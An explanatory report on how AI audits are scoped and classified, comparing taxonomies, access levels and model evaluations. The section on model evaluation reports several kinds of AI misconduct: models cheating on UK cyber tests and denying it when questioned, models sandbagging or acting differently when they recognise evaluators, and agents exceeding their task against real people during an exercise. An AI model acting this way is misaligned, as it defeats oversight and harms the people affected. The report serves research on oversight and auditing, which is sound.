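# What an AI audit should cover: models, products, companies and ecosystems

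## What is an AI audit, and what does its scope decide?

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the people, data and organisations behind it, that aims to hold someone to account. Audits are routine in finance, health care and food safety, but came later to AI. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed the field for the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, and called AI audits "poorly defined", which makes it hard for outsiders to check a company's claim to have had one. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, similarly observes that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weak points) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different work. A law that requires one of them may therefore result in a superficial check done only to comply.

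An audit's scope is the set of choices about which target to examine, which harms to look for, when to look, what standard to apply and how much access the auditor has. Two competent auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same app because one tested the software's answers and the other studied the children using it.

### What makes an assessment an audit

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic audit studies and the work of journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the explicit or implicit aim of accountability.

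An independent auditor is operationally distinct from the engineers who built the system. Even employees of the same company can qualify if they work separately enough from the builders. An audit also needs a specific real-world target, so a toy model that researchers train for their own experiment does not qualify. When a product is closed, auditors can examine a widely used open-source component instead. For example, auditors of Proctorio's exam-monitoring software examined the open-source computer-vision code it uses.

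The expectations can be as vague as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule in hiring, under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Accountability is the part that excludes the most academic work, because the findings have to inform a consequential judgement about the technology. Birhane and colleagues left out many papers that studied fairness or safety in the abstract.

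*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses a stricter definition, reserving the word "audit" for work in which the auditor has formal access to the system and reaches a determined outcome, such as a pass or a fail. A newspaper's investigation of an app would not qualify, although Birhane and colleagues would count it as an audit. The stricter definition gives readers a clearer result, but a company could prevent any investigation of its system from counting as an audit by refusing access.

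*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "audit" from three overlapping terms. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. Assessment means verification, evaluation or both. An audit is a kind of assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

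Suppose a developer evaluates its model on a set of school mathematics questions and announces that it answers 92% correctly. An outsider who reruns the test and gets the same score has verified the claim. Neither has done an audit, because nobody has established what score a children's tutor ought to reach, whether these questions resemble real homework, or what should happen if the model falls short. NTIA's *independent evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, similarly states that evaluations presented as audits need criteria for both the audit and the auditor.

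Buck, in *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, describes the gap as the difference between generating facts and analysing evidence. Running the benchmark generates a fact, which somebody still has to weigh. Buck thinks the two jobs call for different skills and perhaps different organisations, and finds it "pretty weird" that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* group them together. This is mainly an argument about who should do each job, and an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it still requires both.

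"Assurance" causes further confusion. Brundage and colleagues use it for what an audit provides. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a broader and friendlier activity that examines both how a system is built and its results, throughout the system's life. The paper reserves "audit" for a more punitive check on outcomes, usually after deployment. It acknowledges that other researchers use "audit" for both, which is the common usage in the debate about scope.

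### From the model to the ecosystem

In an invented example of what an auditor might examine, a small company sells teenagers an app that helps with homework and also acts as a companion to talk to in the evening. The company rents a language model from a large developer instead of training its own. It instructs the model to behave like a warm older friend, and adds a filter for dangerous content and a memory of past conversations. It advertises the app as "a study partner who is always there".

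| Layer | What it takes in | A fault that could arise there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network alone | It gives way and accepts a wrong answer when the pupil insists |
| System | The model with its instructions, filter, memory and other software | The filter checks messages one at a time and misses a plan for self-harm spread over several |
| Product | The system as offered to teenagers, with its interface, advertising and terms of use | Late-night notifications draw a lonely pupil into longer and longer conversations |
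| Developer | The company that trained the model | It swaps in a new version of the model without telling the app company |
| Deployer | The company that sells the app | Nobody on the staff reads the reports of distress that users send in |
| Ecosystem | The schools, families, workers, data and resources that the app affects or depends on | Teachers receive flawless homework and stop noticing which pupils are struggling |

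Someone who tested only the bare model could find the first of these faults but not the other five. If they then declared the app safe, they would be making what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They would be drawing a conclusion about the whole app from an analysis of one part, even if they tested that part correctly.

The law also distinguishes models from systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that others can integrate into many applications, and a general-purpose AI system is created when someone does so. In practice, auditors often blur the two. The paper reviews 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model, many of which still treat the model's accuracy as the system's performance. One set out to audit systems for classifying melanoma but reported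 only model-level measures such as sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model catches. The paper also cites a count of measures for responsible AI in which more than 57% target the model and 3% target the full system.

Faults in the upper layers can be mundane. Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. Its only recourse was a Google Form. Davis and colleagues use the case to show how little a deployer may control. The app for teenagers would be in the same position, and a pupil who had come to rely on it as a confidant might lose it overnight.

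The developer and deployer can be the same company, as when a developer runs its own chatbot. When they are different companies, the choice of audit target decides which of them faces scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to developers of the most capable models, arguing that improvements by these developers benefit every product built on their models. Such an audit would not cover the app company, but Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk settings also need their own checks. They add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model.

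### The choices that make up scope

After choosing the target, an auditor chooses which harms to look for. Brundage and colleagues propose four groups of harms: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and "emergent social phenomena", which include emotional dependence on an AI. An auditor who checked whether the rented model would help with a cyberattack might have good reasons to pass it but learn nothing about whether users become emotionally dependent on it.

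Broader audits are harder to compare, however. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation in Washington, describes a range from open-ended exploration to measuring one defined metric. Exploration can find harms that nobody had foreseen. A single metric lets a regulator compare companies and act when one of them crosses a threshold, but an auditor who measures only that metric will miss whatever lies outside it. Bogen's example of the narrow end is New York City's required audits of hiring software, which measure a specific form of bias and are good for comparison but poorly suited to finding new kinds of discrimination.

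Timing matters for similar reasons. Birhane and colleagues distinguish audits before deployment, during a cycle of redesign and restricted release, and after a system is in wide use. Before launch, an auditor of the teenage app could still get the memory feature changed, but could not yet observe the dependence that builds up over a school year. After launch, that evidence exists, but users may already have been harmed. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) treats one kind of later audit as an extension of benchmark testing that checks whether the system still performs as intended. Findings also go out of date quickly, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

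An audit also depends on the standard it applies. "The app should not harm its users" and "the app should show a helpline in 99% of conversations that mention suicide" could both be standards, but they would lead to very different audits. Bogen recommends fixing the acceptable range of results before the test, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. Even a numerical standard can fail in practice. When a monitor examined the lending company Upstart for discrimination, the monitor and the company could not agree on how to handle statistical uncertainty when deciding whether a fairer and equally accurate lending model existed.

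Access limits what an auditor can learn about any of this. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the usual definitions. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set in training), and train it further to see what it might be capable of. Casper and colleagues add their own category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, deployment details and the developer's internal test results.

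In the example, a black-box tester who gets a safe reply from the app cannot tell whether the model was careful or the filter caught something alarming. Casper and colleagues list this inability to study components separately among the main weaknesses of black-box work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum any audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being examined. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum for any audit can still be too little for a rigorous one.

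Besides access to the model, an auditor also needs information about it and time to work on it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these three needs separately, and notes that two outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

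"Grey-box" also has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a work on investigating AI incidents, uses the term for the access of a company that deploys someone else's model. The app company has its own instructions, filter settings and conversation logs, but not the model's weights or training data. An auditor with the same access could trace how the self-harm messages got past the filter, but could not look inside the model.

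### Who does the auditing

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists regulators, academics, civil society groups, investigative journalists and specialised law firms among the outsiders who already check algorithmic systems. Consultancies also check them under contract, and companies' own audit teams do so as employees. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, describes newer proposals for independent verification organisations that would certify models, a single testing body, and outside assessors who would work inside AI companies.

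Auditors under contract usually get better access, but they also have a reason to keep the client happy. *Outsider Oversight* cites clear precedents from other industries in which auditors' judgement suffered because the audited company selected or paid them. Auditors without a contract choose their own questions, but Birhane and colleagues find that they struggle to get information and risk retaliation when they publish. Bogen's report treats independence as a matter of degree, depending on who picks the systems and the questions, who controls publication, and whether the auditor hopes for more work from the same client. METR, a research organisation that has tested models in partnership with their developers, has cautioned against treating that work as meaningful oversight.

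Writers disagree about what to call these auditors, mostly over the outside firm that a company hires. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contractual relationship to the target "internal", even a separate firm. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls the hired firm a "second party" and keeps "third party" for organisations with no contract, a usage that Bogen's report also describes. Brundage and colleagues, like much of the policy debate, count the hired firm as a third party if it is properly independent, and ask it to disclose its financial ties. Kim and colleagues require only that a third party be outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Below, "third-party auditor" means anyone outside the audited company, paid or unpaid.

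This difference will soon matter in practice. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, under a voluntary accord that sets no deadline for finishing the work. By Birhane and colleagues' definition, all of these auditors will be internal.

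## How do researchers sort AI audits into kinds?

Researchers have published several competing lists of the work an AI auditor might do. The lists overlap and sometimes use the same word for different things, mostly because they were written for different purposes. Birhane and colleagues wanted to describe audits that academics had already published. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, wanted a procedure that developers and lawmakers could adopt. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, wanted to work out which audits governments should conduct themselves. Bogen wanted to help policymakers choose an assessment that suits their goal.

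### What academics had audited by 2022

Birhane and colleagues collected their 341 papers from 2018 to 2022 by reading through conference proceedings and by keyword search, then sorted them by hand. They first separated audits from commentary on auditing, which includes proposals for new methods and critiques of the practice. They then divided the audits into audits of datasets and audits of products, models or algorithms.

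Birhane and colleagues deliberately combined three kinds of audit in that last category because the auditors used similar methods. Some of the papers studied a product, such as YouTube's comment moderation. Others studied only the model behind a product, such as the models that the US Internal Revenue Service uses in its tax audits. The rest studied what Birhane and colleagues call the algorithms used to build a model, though most people would now call their example, GPT-3, a model. Audits of datasets, such as the image collection ImageNet, tend to use different methods, so they put those in a separate category.

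The researchers added ecosystem audits as a category while sorting the papers, because some went beyond datasets, models and products to study the communities and surroundings that an AI system affects or relies on. In one of these, Brown and colleagues held workshops with front-line child welfare workers and with families affected by child welfare agencies' algorithms.

The percentages that Birhane and colleagues report work out to 212 audits of products, models or algorithms, 46 data audits, 15 ecosystem audits and 64 commentary papers among the 337 papers with an abstract. So nearly a fifth of the "audit studies" discuss auditing without auditing anything, and about 4% are ecosystem audits.

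The abstracts also suggest that ecosystem audits are a different sort of work. Six of the 15 mention interviews, workshops or other qualitative methods, compared with 13 of the 212 product, model and algorithm audits. None of the 15 mentions benchmarks, which appear in 14 of the 46 data audits. These are only word counts, and 15 papers is a small group. The search did not cover economics and sociology journals, which may well publish more research on workplaces and communities, so 4% could be an underestimate for academia as a whole.

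Because of the merger, nobody can tell from these totals how many auditors studied a bare model and how many studied a product that people use. But Birhane and colleagues say that most of the audits were product-level case studies, typically of specific deployed systems. So the complaint that auditors look only at models does not fit this literature very well. It better fits later proposals for auditing general-purpose models, which became much more prominent after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022.

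### Three layers for generative AI

Mökander and colleagues start from a change in how AI reaches its users. In the past, one company would usually design a model for one purpose and deploy it. Now one developer trains a general model and many other companies adapt it. The developer cannot foresee every use, and the companies may know little about the model's training. The chapter builds on a 2023 article about large language models and proposes audits at three layers.

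A governance audit examines the developer. The auditor reviews the developer's management and risk procedures, documents how it designed, trained and tested the model, and establishes who is responsible if something fails.

A model audit happens after the initial training and before anyone adapts the model to a particular use. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least the model's performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, and information security, meaning how hard it is to extract the training data. They would test a property in a model audit only if it matters socially, carries over predictably to later applications, and can be measured with existing tools. Unjust discrimination often doesn't meet these criteria, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the country's laws.

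An application audit examines a product or service built on the model, and has two parts:

- A functionality audit checks whether the application's purpose is lawful and ethical, and whether it matches the uses that the developer intended for the model.
- An impact audit ignores the design and purpose, and looks only at the effects on users, groups and the natural environment.

For the homework app, a functionality auditor would ask whether the developer intended its model to act as a companion for teenagers. An impact auditor would look at what happens to the pupils, such as whether they sleep less or see their friends less.

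The audits at different layers are supposed to inform one another. An auditor can compare the app with the model's intended uses only if the developer has stated them, which a governance audit is meant to ensure. Records of how applications behave should also go back to the developer, and a governance auditor should check that the developer has a way to use them.

Mökander and colleagues see a false dichotomy in the argument that auditors should look only at applications because that is where people get hurt. Some risks, such as those from the choice of training data, are easier to address at the developer level, while others show up only in use.

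The scheme still has gaps, some of them deliberate. Mökander and colleagues consider adding governance audits for the companies that build applications, but leave them out to keep the scheme practical. An application auditor would check that the homework app has a plan for monitoring and reporting failures, and might discover that nobody reads the reports of distress, but no one would audit the app company's management as a whole. Mökander and colleagues also want governance and model audits to be compulsory for every developer of generative AI, and application audits to be "more selective", so the audit closest to the user is also the one a product could most easily avoid. They think audits are unlikely to help much with the loss of jobs to automation, which will probably need social and political reform.

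### Sorting audits by who should do them

Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft safety and for cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. Public bodies were more involved where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and the company's claims were expensive to check. To apply this finding to advanced AI, they divided audits into governance, security and model audits, because these differ in those respects.

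Based on that division, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern critical risks and require access to the model's inner workings. They suggest that private auditors under public oversight could handle governance audits, security audits and tests of the model from the outside.

They restrict the scheme to audits "relevant to the development and provision of the AI model", so they explicitly exclude product audits. This narrows their question, and they do not argue that products need no auditing. But if a government used the scheme as its complete list of audits, no audit would cover products such as the homework app.

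Stein and colleagues take the terms "data audit" and "ecosystem audit" from Birhane and colleagues, and place both under governance. They use "ecosystem audit" to cover environmental reporting, labour and the supply chain. They describe governance audits as mainly qualitative work that examines a company's documents, so an auditor might read a developer's account of the pay and conditions of the people who label its data. Birhane and colleagues illustrate ecosystem audits with workshops for families and child welfare workers, which have no obvious place in that description.

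Research on people does appear elsewhere in the scheme, under model audits. Stein and colleagues list four common tiers of these:

1. Benchmarks, such as sets of multiple-choice questions.
2. Adversarial tests from the outside, in which testers try to make the model produce something it should not.
3. Adversarial tests with access to the model's internals or with extra software built around it.
4. Systemic impact evaluations, which include studies of how people interact with AI, and "uplift" studies of how much a model adds to what people can already do.

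The fourth tier would need social scientists and could draw on data about how people use the model. It also includes audits of particular areas of society, which nobody has developed yet. So a "model audit" in this scheme could mean following a group of users for months, whereas in Mökander and colleagues' scheme it ends before the first application reaches the public.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly divides the work of a company's own auditors into model, system and governance levels. "System" here means the controls around the model, such as protection of its weights, monitoring for misuse, and incident response. This is close to what Stein and colleagues call security. The EU's AI Act uses "system" quite differently, to mean roughly what a user would recognise as the chatbot. The paper acknowledges that a system-level audit can establish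 whether a company would detect a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed. A company could truthfully say it had commissioned a "system-level audit" even if the auditor had never studied a conversation with its chatbot.

### Three meanings of "broad"

Bogen does not sort audits by target. The report for the Center for Democracy & Technology places them on a grid, with the specificity of the question on one axis and the independence of the assessor on the other. It calls the first of these "scope" and divides it into four bands:

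- Exploratory work looks for harms without a fixed list, for example by interviewing communities that a system might affect.
- Structured work goes through a defined set of harms.
- Focused work investigates one harm, such as a system's effect on elections, preferably by several methods.
- Specific work measures one thing against a benchmark or requirement, or checks one claim.

Independence ranges from low, as when developers assess their own product, to high, as when a journalist investigates without the company's cooperation. In a talk about the grid, Bogen placed New York City's audits of hiring software at high specificity and medium to high independence. Companies' open-ended red teaming before a release has low independence but a very wide scope, and neither kind of audit is better in general.

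Two audits of hiring software show why audits should be classified by independence as well as by target. Both checked a company's claims about bias in its software, so a scheme based only on targets would treat them as the same kind of audit. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its video-interview assessments, then required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see the report. Readers could not tell from the report how far HireVue had influenced the description of the findings. Academic researchers audited the other company, pymetrics, and published their contract, protocol and budget. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a research grant to their university before they delivered any results, and it could not edit the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest.

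The grid has the opposite weakness, because Bogen sets aside, for clarity, whether an assessment looks at a technical artefact, a sociotechnical system (the technology together with the people and institutions around it) or an organisation. On this grid, an open-ended attempt to break a bare model has a wide scope, while counting how many teenagers use the homework app after midnight has a narrow one, even though it studies the product in real life.

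Researchers also distinguish between narrow and broad conceptions of auditing. In the narrow conception, an auditor sends inputs to a system and draws conclusions from the outputs. This resembles the older field experiments on housing discrimination, which Bogen describes as ancestors of many specific tests of AI. In the broad conception, an auditor also examines how an organisation builds and manages its systems, as auditors of corporate IT have long done. The two can be combined. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the EU's conformity assessments for high-risk systems as checks of documents and risk management together with testing.

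An audit that is broad in this sense could take place entirely in the developer's offices, without the auditor meeting any users, while a narrow one could test a finished product under realistic conditions. So people who call for "broader" audits might want more open-ended questions, more attention to management, or more attention to the people around the technology, and an audit that provides one of these may not provide the others.

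### The categories side by side

The table compares the three main schemes that sort audits by target. It omits Bogen's grid because an audit of anything in the first column could fall anywhere on that grid.

| What the auditor examines | Birhane and colleagues | Mökander and colleagues | Stein and colleagues | Where the same word differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Product/model/algorithm audit | Model audit | Model audit | "Algorithm" includes GPT-3 for Birhane and colleagues; the other schemes would treat it as a model |
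| Training data | Data audit | Governance audit, sometimes model audit | Governance audit | "Data audit" means studying the dataset for Birhane and colleagues, but falls under a mainly documentary review for Stein and colleagues |
| Protection against intruders | No separate category | No separate category | Security audit | "Information security" means keeping training data from leaking out of the model for Mökander and colleagues, and protecting the company's information for Stein and colleagues |
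| The product in use | Product/model/algorithm audit | Application audit | Excluded | "Product" shares a category with "model" for Birhane and colleagues |
| Effects on users and society | Product/model/algorithm audit or ecosystem audit | Application audit (impact part) | Model audit (systemic impact tier) | "Model audit" ends before release for Mökander and colleagues, but includes user studies for Stein and colleagues |
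| The developer's management | No separate category | Governance audit | Governance audit | "Governance" also covers labour and the environment for Stein and colleagues |
| The deployer's management | No separate category | Left out to keep the scheme practical | No separate category | None |
| Labour, supply chain and environment | Ecosystem audit | Application audit, for the environment | Governance audit | "Ecosystem" includes affected communities for Birhane and colleagues, but not in the examples of Stein and colleagues |

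Researchers use "white-box" to describe different levels of access. Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient*, use it for full access to the model and treat company documents separately. Mökander and colleagues follow another classification, in which "white-box" auditing also requires access to the company's documents, facilities and staff. In that classification, being able to change the model's parameters is only medium access. An auditor whose contract promises "white-box access" would do well to ask which meaning applies.

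Newer lists add more inconsistencies. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* has six kinds of audit: functional, operational, human-AI interaction, safety and security, compliance, and large-scale impact. Its functional audits check whether a deployed system still works reliably, while the functionality audits of Mökander and colleagues examine whether an application should have that purpose. The six kinds also mix targets with aims, since an auditor could check any of the other five for compliance with a law. Davis and colleagues use another heading, "system integration audits", for their documents, which range from an audit of brain-haemorrhage software at a British teleradiology company to a sociotechnical audit of police facial recognition. Birhane and colleagues might well have put those two audits in different categories.

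### Is the dispute about labels or substance?

The labels for kinds of audit can mislead readers about what an audit covers. Stein and colleagues do consider users, workers and the environment, although their headings, "governance, security and model", don't mention them. User studies can count as model audits, but any given model audit may not include one.

Definitions can also make the model the default target of an audit without excluding other targets. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* describes AI audits as structured evaluations of how well "models and methods" meet specific requirements, although it also cites evaluations of broader societal impacts. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes outsiders who assess "AI models or systems". Neither phrase mentions the company or the people affected, whereas Brundage and colleagues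 include the whole company in their definition.

A fairer test is to compare which of the homework app's faults each scheme would lead an auditor to look for. In Stein and colleagues' scheme, a model audit could reveal that the model accepts a wrong answer when a pupil insists on it. A governance audit might reveal that the developer changes models without telling its customers. But the app company's filter, late-night notifications and unread reports of distress belong to the product or its deployer, which the scheme leaves out. The teachers who no longer notice struggling pupils would come up only if someone developed a suitable audit of schools.

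An application audit, as Mökander and colleagues describe it, could cover the filter and the notifications if somebody selected the app for audit. An impact auditor could also ask about the teachers. But it would be hard to show that this app had caused the problem. Mökander and colleagues point out that researchers have struggled to establish even whether Facebook's recommendation algorithm causes polarisation.

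The disagreement about products is therefore mostly about substance. Changing the names would not bring the app into Stein and colleagues' scheme, and a study of how people use the underlying model would not show how this company's notifications affect teenagers. Leaving products out is reasonable in a paper about who should audit developers, but it would be a serious gap in a country's whole auditing regime unless another authority was already checking them.

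More of the disagreement about ecosystems comes from labels. Stein and colleagues include labour, supply chains, the environment and effects on society, but under headings where a reader might not look for them. Researchers still disagree about the method, especially about whom the auditor has to listen to. Two auditors could examine the working conditions of a developer's data labellers and both call the result an ecosystem audit. One could check the developer's report and find every document in order, while the other could interview the labellers and hear that they are afraid to complain.

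## What does a model evaluation show, and what does it miss?

A model evaluation tests what a trained network can do or tends to do under chosen conditions. Most outside testing of advanced AI takes this form. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that outside testers concentrated on technical systems, "often just models", and seldom examined how developers manage risk. Most testers had only black-box access, and they ran one-off tests instead of monitoring systems continuously.

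### From a threat to a score

An evaluator first chooses a threat or property to measure. This may be a capability, such as breaking into a computer network, or a propensity, such as a tendency to deceive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and in 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The next step is to build a test that represents the threat. AISI uses a suite of narrow tasks and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks. Experts build each range from computers, services and security flaws, arranged so that an attacker must get through one stage to reach the next. The model starts with access to the network and must complete the rest without human help. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI also assessed GPT-5.5's safeguards.

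The evaluator then tries to draw out the model's best performance, a step researchers call elicitation. A model might fail at an attack when it can only write text, but succeed when it has a command line and time to retry. AISI reports its main trend for models limited to 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They might do better with a higher limit, so a score depends on the tools and token limit the testers chose as well as on the model.

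AISI scores the narrow tasks by estimating a "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the leading models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, for 80% reliability. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 5.9-fold at the faster one. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded the faster trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that both models scored close to 100%, so the tests had become too easy to measure their full ability.

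On the ranges, GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the full simulated attacks. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the network had no active defences, and AISI notes that its ranges have no defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts. The result is therefore evidence that GPT-5.5 can complete a complex attack on an undefended company network, but it doesn't show whether the model could break into a well-defended bank.

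Evaluators also have to read through a model's attempts to tell whether it passed by skill or by a shortcut. When AISI checked whether five leading models would break the rules of its cyber tests, all five did, and most did not admit it when questioned (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### What each method can establish

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. It lets an evaluator compare models on those tasks under the same conditions, but it may not support a broader claim. If the questions were in the training data, the model may have memorized the answers. Even new questions may test something other than the skill the benchmark is named after. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test that uses simulated medical consultations, found that most of the models' apparent accuracy came from exploiting the answer choices rather than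 from open-ended reasoning.

A test's format can also make a model look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for consumers, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test resembled an exam, because the chatbot had to choose A, B, C or D and could not ask the patient anything. They gave five newer models 17 scenarios, both in that format and as messages a patient might write, and the models scored 6.4 percentage points higher on the messages.

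In an adversarial test, one successful attack proves that the model can fail in that way. Failed attacks prove much less, because a more skilled team, or the same team with another month, might have succeeded. The evaluator can conclude from them only that testers with a certain level of skill, time and access did not break the model.

Studying a model's internals can help establish whether its test results reflect its actual ability and usual behaviour. A model might "sandbag" (deliberately perform below its ability) or behave better because it recognises a test. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models answered apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models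 sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones do not, so an auditor who reads only the text will miss the recognition.

Auditors disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems. He also says the field does not yet know how to solve the problem of models hiding what they recognise. For now, examining a model's internals can provide evidence that a score is misleading, but it cannot prove that the model is hiding nothing. Few outsiders have the access needed to try.

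### What evaluation reports leave out

Readers learn about these choices only from the evaluation report. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers such as METR and AISI, and scored each from 0 to 2 on how fully it disclosed nine kinds of information. The scores did not reflect the quality of the evaluations, so a report could earn full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed the work, and why.

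The reports did best on limitations, scope and method, with average scores between 1.15 and 1.30. But only seven of the 20 gave any details of the testers' access and resources, and none of those seven gave a full account. Suppose one team has three days with the public chatbot, another has three months with the filters switched off, and neither gets the model to give instructions for a weapon. The second team's failure is much better evidence of safety, but readers of the other 13 reports could not have told which kind of test had been done.

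Only three reports, all from developers, disclosed anything about the integrity of the process, such as who selected the testers, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had. Even these mostly described the people whose performance was compared with the model's. The seven reports by outside testers scored zero, although independence is the main reason for using an outsider.

None of the 20 reports specified when its findings would no longer apply, for example after further training or a change in the software around the model. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two called for disclosure of access and resources, and only eight for disclosure of matters such as selection and payment. They propose an "audit card", a checklist of this information to accompany each evaluation. They acknowledge that filling it in would take time that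 testers often lack.

### The case for concentrating on models

A change to a model can reach a huge number of people at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after an update made ChatGPT flatter users, reported that the chatbot had 500 million weekly users. The company restored an earlier version of the model for them in about a day. Developers also rent out their models, so a correction can spread to products that no auditor has examined. The company behind the homework app could not easily retrain its rented model to stop accepting wrong answers, but if the developer fixed the fault, every tutoring app that adopted the new version would benefit.

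Model tests also make comparison easier. AISI can put models from rival developers through the same range. It found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had narrowed the gap with the leading models in cyber skills. In its 2025 tests they had been six to ten months behind. A government could use that estimate to work out how long it has before a skill becomes freely available. A comparison of the homework app with a bank's assistant would be much harder to interpret, because they have different users, filters and purposes.

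Some dangers also exist before there is any product to audit. According to The Decoder, AISI sees growing skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A developer trying to improve a model's programming could therefore also make it capable of hacking. The model might do harm inside the company, or after a theft, even if the company never sells it.

A model might even do harm during an evaluation, so an audit that waits for a product can come too late. In August 2026 AISI reported an incident from an exercise that tested seven models on two cyber ranges, in a total of 122 runs. The agents had internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, they went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls before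 resuming most of its work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

These are good reasons to test models first, and to prioritize the most dangerous capabilities when skilled evaluators are scarce. They apply less well to harms that arise from a particular product, such as the homework app's late-night notifications, which the developer's correction would not turn off.

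### Four ways to draw the wrong conclusion

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor of an AI developer can make an abstraction error, which means treating a sound finding about one part as if it applied to the whole.

"Portfolio blindness" means examining a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. Developers run many systems at once, including research models, previews for partners and versions for particular customers. Even one name can cover several models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch the previous May. Before releasing the update that made the model flatter users, the company tried it on a small number of them. An auditor who tested the version of "GPT-4o" that most people had during that trial could have found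 no problem while some users were already talking to the faulty version.

"Configuration drift" occurs when the auditor tests the right system but someone later changes it. The change can be as small as a new line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began answering questions on various topics with false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans. By the next day it seemed normal again, so a test the day before would have missed the problem, and a test the day after might have missed it too. xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code-review process, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The company did not reveal exactly what the employee had changed, but it promised new checks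 on changes to Grok's prompts.

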